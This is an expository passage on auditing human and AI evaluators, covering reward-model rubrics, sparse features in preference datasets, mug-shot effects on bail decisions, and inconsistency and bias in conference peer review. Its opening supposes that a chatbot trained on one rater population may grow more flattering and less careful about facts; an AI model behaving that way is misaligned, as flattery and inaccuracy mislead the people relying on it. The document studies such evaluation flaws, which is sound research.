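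A chatbot trained to please population A might therefore become more flattering and less careful about facts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' tastes, because the two groups also saw different prompts and answers. If B's prompts led chatbots to invent facts more often, B's rubric would stress accuracy even if both groups had the same preferences. A cleaner test would have both groups judge the same pairs of answers.

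The webpage reward model preferred a page with broken buttons. The rubric for this model gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to usability and reliability, as one would expect from raters comparing how pages looked.

The rubrics fitted to population A's reward model were 76% accurate, so the judge using them still chose differently from the reward model on about a quarter of new pairs. The 64% for rubrics fitted to users' votes may measure agreement with those votes instead, though Sodhi and colleagues don't specify this. That difference alone could explain the gap between the two figures. Suppose a rubric predicts the raters' usual choice on 76% of pairs, and individual votes differ from the usual choice one time in five. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rubric will match 0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2, or about 66%, of the votes.

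Overall agreement also doesn't show that each line of a rubric is true. The judge may already share a preference that the rubric describes, or may ignore a line, so a rubric can predict well even if one of its lines is false. The writer has presumably seen many rubrics in its training, so it is likely to include standard criteria such as "clarity and structure" whether or not the reward model responds to them. An auditor can test for this by deleting one line at a time and measuring how much agreement falls, using the judge's agreement without any rubric as a baseline. A single rubric can also be too coarse for mixed material. Sodhi and colleagues note that sales reports and legal documents, for example, may call for different criteria.

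### Generating pairs with different predicted verdicts

A rubric can contain only ideas that a language model generates. Ludwig and Mullainathan searched the decisions of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for patterns that nobody had thought of. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence.

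They trained one model on the defendant's charge, record, age and gender, and another on the mug shot alone. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The photo model reached 0.625 and the two models combined reached 0.780, so the photo alone achieved 0.125/0.280, or 45%, of the combined model's gain over chance. The photo model explained 0.03 of the variance and the combined model 0.11, which puts the photo's share at 27%. Both percentages are shares of what the combined model could predict, and it left most of the variation in judges' decisions unexplained.

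Demographic features, ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, and laypeople's guesses about the judge's decision together explained 22% of the variation in the photo model's predictions. To find out what else the model had learned, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of faces that were as similar as possible but had different predicted chances of detention.

They first trained an image generator on mug shots. The generator represents each face as a point in an abstract space, where nearby points produce similar faces. The procedure starts from a random face and moves through this space in the direction that changes the predicted chance of detention fastest. Changing the pixels directly doesn't work, because the result soon stops looking like a face. Comparing real mug shots doesn't work well either, because any two people differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction.

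The researchers had online workers describe the differences between the faces. If the researchers had come up with a hypothesis themselves, nobody could have told whether it came from the procedure or from their imagination. They compare this danger to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. The workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, learned the right answer each time, and earned money for correct guesses. Their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%, so the pairs contained a pattern that people could learn. The workers then described the pattern in words, and a sizable share of them named the same feature.

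A separate group of people rated real mug shots for that feature, and their ratings correlated with the model's predictions. This step checks whether people who never saw the generated pairs understand the words the same way. The team then made new pairs that held the first feature constant, and a second feature emerged.

The first feature was how well-groomed the defendant looked, and the second was how "heavy-faced" they looked, meaning how wide or round their face was. Judges released people with either feature more often. Detention rates for the most and least groomed quarters of defendants differed by 5.5 percentage points, and the gap for heavy faces was 7 points. For comparison, judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall, and the gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was 4.8 points. The two features were new even to staff at a public defender's office and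 a legal aid society. The core results also held in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside until a journal accepted their article.

Using the face might be defensible under the law's narrow standard if it were a good guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with a rough calculation. A one-unit rise in the photo model's prediction goes with a rise of 0.696 in the detention rate, and a one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk goes with a rise of 0.610. If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the photo model's prediction would have to go with a rise of 0.696/0.610, or 1.14, in rearrests. Among released defendants, the actual figure was 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants for the overall figure to reach 1.14. The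 researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making an error.

They don't claim to have shown that grooming or face shape causes detention. In a further experiment, laypeople acted as judges, using defendants' criminal records and randomly altered photographs to decide whom to jail. They jailed less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. So appearance can influence this kind of decision, although real judges also see the defendant in person and may hear from police and lawyers.

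The procedure can still attach the wrong name to a real pattern. If two features always change together in the generated faces, workers may name the more visible one when the model responds to the other. The second group's ratings could still correlate with the predictions, because the two features are likely to go together in real photographs too. The procedure also can't reveal a feature that the generator can't draw or that people have no words for.

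### Sparse features in preference data

Text has no simple equivalent of a morphed face, but an auditor can look for the ways in which pairs of answers usually differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this without choosing features beforehand, so their search isn't limited to undesirable ones. They convert each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for any pair.

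The features have no names at first, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits it better. The description is kept if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

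Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. HH-RLHF contains judgements of how helpful and harmless answers are, PRISM contains conversations about contentious topics, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
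|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Many preferences differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains a reward model on conflicting preferences. On Chatbot Arena, refusals were penalized in many cases where refusing was right and the other answer was unsafe.

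The method also shows what a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair express secular values, an auditor can't tell from the votes whether raters prefer secular or traditional ones. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, which produced more variety in content. An auditor can run this part of the analysis before paying anyone to vote.

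The result for sustainability is accurate but can mislead. The annotators were probably objecting to an irrelevant topic, because when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The method is prone to this kind of misreading because it analyses the answers without the prompts, so it can't distinguish relevant mentions from irrelevant ones. A reward model trained on the same votes might also learn the wrong rule and penalise answers about sustainability even when the user asks for them.

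The test for keeping a description is also lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, so it may account for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Other evidence suggests that the features capture something people care about. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Three machine learning researchers judged all 47 of the features they reviewed to be interpretable and 41 to be helpful, but these ratings don't establish that the descriptions are true.

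A statement that is true on average may be false for many individuals. Community Alignment annotators generally disliked paragraphs in place of bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

Other researchers look for sparse features inside the scoring model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o reads the texts that activate each feature and names their common theme, such as ethical considerations or mathematical reasoning. The evidence that a feature matters is again its correlation with people's preferences. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the ten features of a language model that best separate good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Four of them relate to correctness, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has developed internal mechanisms for judging correctness. However, one of the labels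 is "Negation or disagreement". True answers on this test often contradict a misconception, so a feature that only detects negation could also separate good answers from bad.

### Patterns written as code

Two people may interpret a description in ordinary language differently and disagree about, for example, whether an answer "deflects". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) avoid this by writing every hypothesis as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for more than 300 words. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. They then test whether each pattern is associated with a particular label in one part of the data, and repeat the test on another part.

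A model trained on the data may not use every pattern in it, so the last stage tests a pattern by editing the texts. A language model rewrites a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. If the trained model's prediction changes, the model was using the pattern or something removed along with it. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label.

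The main test was on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten, and the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The pattern most strongly linked to a label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second, which usually meant a contradiction, but the edits did not confirm that either model used it.

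That failure is weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and removing the pattern still lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, slightly more than for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT. Film reviews provide better evidence that a strongly correlated pattern can have little effect. None of the 13 patterns tested on reviews passed. Words such as "worst" and "excellent" correlated strongly with a review's rating, but removing them while keeping the reviewer's opinion hardly changed BERT's predictions.

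Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing stage, on RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being chosen. They interpret this as evidence that the mathematics part rewards a teacherly opening over correctness, which goes further than the evidence supports. Perhaps a language model that was good at mathematics also often began that way, in which case the chosen answers were better.

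Another pattern that passed both rounds of testing was the names of the Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter*, which multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 3.6. The researchers attributed this to noise from a particular topic. Repeating the test on held-out data may not catch such noise, because both parts of the data can contain answers to the same question.

Code also limits what the search can find, because it is harder to write a test for a condescending tone than for a length threshold. In the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. The labels may not depend on surface features, or they may depend on features that the code couldn't express.

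### Faithfulness, novelty and cost

The methods' statements describe different things. An ARGO rubric describes the reward model, m(x), so it could include an error that the raters never made. The features that Movva and colleagues found describe the raters' votes, and a reward model trained on those votes may not have learned them. Ludwig and Mullainathan compared their two features with both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions, which makes it less likely that the features exist only in the model. Ravuru and Srivastava have the most direct evidence of what a model uses, because they change the text and observe how the prediction changes. However, an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the change in the prediction is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

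A readable description also leaves out part of what the full model has learned. On average, sparse features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so an auditor of HH-RLHF who relied on the list of features would miss most of what the reward model had learned.

The face study has the strongest claim to novelty, since it compared its findings with earlier research and with what people who work in the courts already knew. ARGO's main criteria are mostly familiar, but it contributes their order and the exceptions to them. Sparse features tend to be more specific. Movva and colleagues compared them with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads pairs of answers and proposes general principles. Of each method's top 50 features across five datasets,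 43 of the sparse features predicted votes significantly, compared with 28 of the principles. The earlier method also missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. In the sentence task, code patterns mostly recovered known biases, but they can capture more than word counts. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most closely tied to the labels were all insults, while the code patterns also picked up mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked.

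Generating faces probably required the most resources. It used tens of thousands of court cases, a custom image generator and several groups of paid participants. ARGO needs no new human feedback, but it reruns the judge on training pairs for every candidate rubric. The sparse-feature method tries five descriptions for each of 32 features and checks each description on 300 pairs, so a language model makes 48,000 short judgements per dataset. A full run of UNMASK on the sentence task cost $9.54 in language model fees, with $2.42 for finding the patterns and $7.12 for making and checking the edited texts.

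## Measuring how inconsistent evaluators are

A statement such as "hedged answers lose points" describes an evaluator's average behaviour. To measure how much individual verdicts vary around that average, an auditor has to examine the feedback itself. Tired raters, a misleading layout and real differences of taste can all produce the same agreement rate, so the auditor needs a separate test for each of four kinds of inconsistency.

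| Inconsistency | Test | What else could cause the result |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator over time | Repeat identical items after a delay, with the first verdicts hidden | Learning between the two rounds |
| One evaluator across equivalent presentations | Swap the order of two answers, or reword an item without changing its meaning | Ordinary variation over time, or rewording that does change the meaning |
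| Different evaluators on the same item | Give the item to independent evaluators and compare their agreement with chance | Each evaluator's own variation over time |
| An overall score that doesn't fit the evaluator's criterion scores | Predict the overall score from the criterion scores and measure the gap | A good reason that no criterion covers |

### One evaluator over time

An auditor first has to decide what counts as the same verdict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared only which answer each participant preferred in its three-day repeat, so a participant who moved from "much better" to "slightly better" still counted as consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 100-point ratings and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency.

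In PRISM, the dataset of conversations on contentious topics, they found 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. One annotator rated a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real opinion to report, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

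These cases can't show how common instability is, because the team selected them for being unstable. The labels are also partly a matter of definition, since a non-attitude is an unstable rating of something that gives people no basis for a view. The labels are still useful because each requires a different response. An auditor can drop ratings that don't reflect an opinion, but needs to ask a better question when a preference depends on what comes to mind.

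A repeat test can miss an error caused by working conditions if those conditions are the same both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may change what raters reward. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's score depends on both the answer and the rater's state.

A reward model learns raters' preferences averaged over all the states in which they worked. Suppose that rested raters choose a comforting answer over a plain one 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 80% of the time, and raters are strained for 40% of their judgements. Overall, they will choose the comforting answer 62% of the time, and a reward model fitted to these data will score it about 0.49 points higher than the plain one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the 62% estimate more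 precise. The effect averages out if strain pushes raters in different directions, but not if it pushes most of them the same way.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they haven't measured an effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, not people who compare chatbot answers, though the same workers may do both. A suitable test would repeat identical items under different conditions, such as before and after a batch of distressing material, because raters under the same strain in both rounds could look perfectly consistent. Existing datasets rarely allow such a test because they seldom record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier.

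### Equivalent presentations

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how wording affects ratings using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 70.8% of the 281 paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

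Wording may not account for all of this. The same person might have given different ratings to identical prompts, so the test needs identical repeats as a control. For example, if an AI judge reversed 12% of its choices when it saw the same pairs again in the same order, and 20% when the order was swapped, only about eight points of the 20% would be due to order. Three pairs of prompts are also a small sample, and people may disagree about whether the prompts in each pair mean the same thing.

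The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so removing them can reverse a majority verdict on harmfulness. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened out these annotators in advance.

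### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The 2021 committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

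The 23.0% disagreement rate is about a third lower than chance would produce. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. Disagreement was more common among accepted papers. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 were for papers that the other committee rejected, so an accepted paper had a 50.6% chance of rejection by the other committee. The overall disagreement rate is much lower because both committees rejected most of the papers.

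Many of the disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if decisions that the chairs had marked as open to change count as agreement. When the organisers later showed chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45% and sided with the other committee in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

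The 23.0% disagreement rate may understate how much the committees disagreed, because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after the first reviews as agreements. Without them, the rate is 26.6%. Discussion raised the correlation between the committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so unanimity within one committee doesn't guarantee that another would agree. The committees also disagreed more about the best papers, choosing 29 and 25 for special presentation with only three in common.

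Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the source of the disagreement in the scores from 2014. They model each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of the three parts are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing leniency, half of the variance comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers of the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence consider that consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between committees, but the committee figure compares average scores, which should be less noisy than individual ones. With three reviewers per committee, their model implies a correlation of about 0.75. One possible reason for the shortfall is that committee members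 influence each other, which would make three reviews less informative than three independent ones.

Cortes and Lawrence call the third part subjective, but it also includes errors that a reviewer wouldn't repeat, because each reviewer scored a paper only once. An auditor can separate these errors from lasting differences of opinion only by having some reviewers judge the same papers twice.

Running two committees takes a lot of extra reviewing, so researchers have tried to estimate the disagreement from ordinary reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using reviews from ICLR, a conference similar to NeurIPS. The simulated disagreement matches the rate at NeurIPS in 2021. This is encouraging, but a single match between different conferences is limited support for the method.

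### Models of individual judges

Because two judges can't hold the same bail hearing, an auditor can compare them by running a model of each on the same case. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate decides whether a defendant can go home on a promise to return to court, known as a personal bond, or must first put up money. The team modeled each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about factors such as age, earlier warrants and the charge.

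An auditor can use the trees to decide where to look for disagreement. On the same cases, the models for Judges 4 and 9 made different predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, compared with about 56% of all defendants. These figures compare models, so an auditor would still need to compare the judges' real decisions about young defendants.

The researchers also compared real decisions on cases with similar records. The same judge reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different judges did so about 55% of the time. The team describes the 55% as close to guessing, but the level of agreement expected by chance depends on how often judges grant bonds. The magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of cases, and two judges who granted it at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The 55% figure therefore suggests that judges release defendants at very different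 rates, or that the comparison included an unusually large share of releases.

Manchanda and colleagues conclude that most judges follow simple rules, but their method makes the judges look more regular than they are. Before fitting the final trees, they removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of a judge's good models could predict. The best tree for Judge 4 was right 66% of the time before this step, and the final tree was right on 92% of the remaining cases. The team read 100 of the removed cases and traced all of them to mistakes on forms, missing records from other counties, or details the data left out.

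Details missing from the data can make a careful judge look inconsistent. Two cases of assault on a family member had similar entries in the data, but only one defendant got a personal bond. According to the hearing forms, that defendant had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child.

### Overall scores that don't fit their criteria

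Reviewers can agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but still give it different overall scores, because they weigh those strengths and weaknesses differently. Philosophers of science call this commensuration bias. Kitch and Shah measured it in 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. Each review has scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Their measure for review i is

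commensuration bias = |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|

where xᵢ is the review's set of criterion scores, yᵢ is its overall score, and f is the function that their algorithm fits to all the reviews. The value f(xᵢ) is therefore roughly the overall score that reviewers as a group give to a paper with those criterion scores.

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 3 for soundness, 3 for presentation and 2 for contribution, but only 2 overall. If f gives 4.6 for those criterion scores (an invented figure), the commensuration bias is |4.6 − 2|, or 2.6 points. If the reviewer had given 3 for contribution and still 2 overall, the gap would have been about 3.8, because an extra point on one criterion adds about 1.2 to the implied score when the other criteria have scores of 3 or 4. It adds only about 0.4 when the others have scores of 1 or 2.

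The median gap was about 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews had a gap of more than 3. Some of this arises because the form offers only certain scores. A reviewer who agrees exactly with an implied score of 4.6 can't enter it, and choosing the nearest option, 4, produces a gap of 0.6. If implied scores were spread evenly between the options, rounding alone would produce a median gap of 0.5.

To estimate the effect on decisions, Kitch and Shah used a simplified rule that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average overall scores. When they replaced every overall score with its implied score and applied the rule again, nearly 16% of decisions changed. If the number of acceptances stays the same, half of those changes are from accept to reject, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers lose their place. Small gaps can have large effects because so many papers are close to the threshold.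 Under the same rule, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by a single step on the scale.

A reviewer may have a good reason for the gap. For example, the paper may raise an ethical problem, or its main result may have no practical use, and none of the three criteria covers this. Kitch and Shah accept that such reasons exist, and that area chairs, not a strict cutoff, make the real decisions. They reply that a change in 16% of decisions is large enough to suggest that differences between reviewers matter. They also propose using the gap to flag reviews for a closer look, and program chairs have already used it to alert the area chairs who handle such reviews. Still, the 16% is a weaker estimate of harm because nobody knows how many of the large gaps had good reasons. Reading the written part of a sample of flagged reviews would help settle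 this.

The measure can also miss real faults. A reviewer who picks an overall score first and then chooses criterion scores to match will have a small gap. If nearly all reviewers give too much weight to novelty, f will too, and the measure won't detect the bias.

### Human and AI reviewers

Kitch and Shah used the same approach to compare human reviewers with two AI models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each group had written about 27,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with overall scores from 1 to 10. As with the hotel reviews, irreducible error is the squared error that remains after fitting the best isotonic function. The last column of the table shows how far each AI model's fitted function is from the human one.

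| Reviewers | Irreducible error | Square root, in points | Average squared distance from the human function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.251 | 1.12 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.57 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.139 | 1.07 | 5.157 |

The human figure combines thousands of people with different tastes, while each AI figure comes from one system, so the figures don't show that a typical human reviewer is four times as erratic as GPT-4o. Suppose that, for the same criterion scores, one person always gives 4 overall and another always gives 6. The best single prediction is 5, so the squared error is 1 even though both people are perfectly consistent. Llama's error can't come from a mixture of people, and more likely reflects randomness in the model's output or features of the papers that the criterion scores leave out. A fairer comparison would fit a separate function to each human reviewer, but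 few people review enough papers for that.

*APRES* (2026) compares the consistency of AI committees with that of human committees at NeurIPS. It measures how often two AI models, or two runs of the same model, reach different decisions on the same papers. The AI committees were more consistent, but their task was easier because the AI judge only had to compare pairs of papers whose reviews had already been written.

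Consistency doesn't make a reviewer accurate. An AI judge that gave every paper a 6 would have an irreducible error of zero. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree and still choose badly. They also found that among the accepted papers from 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05), while among the rejected papers they had some. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and correlations tend to be weaker among papers with similar scores, but the result gives no reason to trust the ranking of accepted papers.

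### When to keep disagreement

Averaging ratings is appropriate when evaluators are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are independent. It can lose information when people have different but stable preferences. If half of an audience rates a joke 9 and the other half rates it 1, the average of 5 matches neither group's view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating a difference as a real preference if each person's rating is stable over time and across wordings, and fits that person's other views. Personalised models are then more suitable than an average, provided that people understand the question in the same way. If they don't, the remedy is a clearer question.

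Groups of evaluators can have their own standards too. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. These figures compare extremes and pool six years of decisions. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could account for much of this gap, since two topics with identical standards would typically differ by about five points if each had 75 papers and a 30% acceptance rate. But a joint test of all topics suggests that some of the differences are real.

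Such differences may be legitimate, because theory and security papers need different kinds of evidence, and area chairs may know that a 5 means more in one field than in another. Xu and colleagues accept this and don't claim that papers with equal scores are equally good. They object that the conference uses one scale for everyone without recording how chairs adjust it, so outsiders can't distinguish a sound adjustment from an arbitrary one. Having reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers would show how their scales compare.

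Cortes and Lawrence defend some variation between committees, even where it involves mistakes. If every committee had the same prejudice against a type of paper, papers of that type would never appear, but varied committees give them a chance. This argument is stronger for research, where authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, than for bail, where a defendant may wait in jail. If one magistrate always detained young defendants and another always released them, both would pass a test that repeats the same cases, but the law is supposed to treat those defendants alike.

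## Telling bias from real differences in quality in peer review

A model can predict reviewers' scores from a paper's layout even if no reviewer cares about layout. Authors who take care with their figures may also take care with their proofs, so tidier papers would tend to have sounder arguments. An auditor who finds this pattern still doesn't know what causes it.

Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *AI-assisted peer review*, which used about 3,300 papers from three conferences: a 2018 meeting on wireless communications and the 2018 and 2019 rounds of ICLR. They trained neural networks on the words in each paper, standard readability scores, and rough measures of layout such as page count, file size and the ratio of text to images. The network for the wireless meeting predicted 74% of decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. For ICLR, the networks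 predicted the average review score on a ten-point scale with a mean error of 0.79 points, a modest improvement on the 0.96 from always guessing the median score.

The team offers two explanations. Surface features may be a good sign of quality, because a paper that reads badly is often weak in other ways too. Or typos and clumsy formatting may create a bad first impression that biases the reviewer's judgement of everything else. An editor who believes the first explanation could use the model to screen out weak papers. If the second is right, this would automate a prejudice, and the editor would do better to warn authors about their formatting, which might especially help those who don't write in their first language. As with the hedged answers, we can't tell which explanation is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

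The inputs also mix superficial features with signs of real quality. The words with the strongest influence on the ICLR network included "github" and "causal", and a paper that mentions GitHub may have released its code, which is a real merit. In an early version of the model, certain first names also counted in a paper's favor. Checco and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned chance patterns in its training data. That is plausible, but a real preference for well-known researchers could produce the same result.

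An auditor needs counterfactual pairs to tell bias from real differences in quality. For layout, some reviewers could read the original paper and others a copy with the formatting corrected. Most research has studied authors' identities instead, because a conference can hide names without altering the paper.

### Hiding names from half the reviewers

To measure bias for or against authors, an experiment needs both single-blind review, where reviewers know who wrote the paper, and double-blind review, where they don't. An earlier study by Peters and Ceci shows why a comparison is necessary. They resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers spotted three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Those rejections may reflect prejudice against obscure authors, or they may reflect the fact that committees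 often disagree about the same paper. Without resubmissions under the original names, nobody can say how many of the eight would have been rejected anyway.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, had a proper comparison. WSDM is a conference on web search and data mining. They split its reviewers at random into two halves and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They then modelled whether a reviewer who saw the names gave a positive score:

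log odds of a positive score = −1.83 + 0.80 × blind quality + 0.74 × top company + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + smaller terms

Blind quality is the average judgement of the reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names, measured in standard deviations. The other terms are 1 if any author qualifies and 0 otherwise. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. A famous author had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications overall.

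An average paper with none of these features has odds of e^−1.83, or 0.16, of getting a positive score, which is a 14% chance. Having an author from a top company multiplies the odds by 2.10 and raises the chance to 25%. A paper would have to be 0.92 standard deviations better in quality to gain as much. The odds multiplier is 1.63 for famous authors and 1.58 for top universities. For papers with a woman among the authors, it is 0.78, which was not statistically significant, although Tomkins and colleagues found a significant effect when they pooled their result with earlier experiments. Seeing names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but average scores were about the same in the two halves.

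Seeing authors' names also changed which papers reviewers asked to review. Reviewers who saw the names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because of its authors, and Tomkins and colleagues warn that this makes the scores harder to compare.

Reviewers who are influenced by authors' names aren't necessarily making an error, since an author's record might be a useful guide to quality. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 530 conference submissions, each reviewed both with and without authors' names. Ratings from the two systems predicted eventual publication about equally well, so seeing names didn't noticeably improve reviewers' judgement. The results on fairness were mixed. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with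 more senior coauthors and rated Asian first authors lower than white ones, but male first authors had a slight advantage in both systems, and it was larger when names were hidden. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same in both systems, which the team attributes partly to noise.

### How a test can find bias that isn't there

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that the WSDM analysis can find a bias where none exists. The main difficulty is that blind reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality. The scores from two blind reviewers of the same WSDM paper had a correlation of only 0.38.

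Suppose that papers from top companies deserve a 7 on average and other papers a 6, and that half of the variation in blind scores within each group is noise. Take one paper from each group, both with a blind score of 6.5. The company paper's score is probably a little too low, and the best estimate of its true quality is halfway between 6.5 and its group's average, or 6.75. The other paper's score is probably too high, and the best estimate of its quality is 6.25. A fair reviewer who looked only at the work would, on average, rate the company paper half a point higher. A regression that treats the two papers as equally good would attribute that half point to the company's name.

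Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviewers with no bias and applied a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When scores were noisy and the groups really did differ in quality, the false alarm rate could reach 50% or more, even if blind reviewers agreed much more than they had at WSDM. Adding papers raised the rate further, because the test became more sensitive while each quality score stayed just as noisy.

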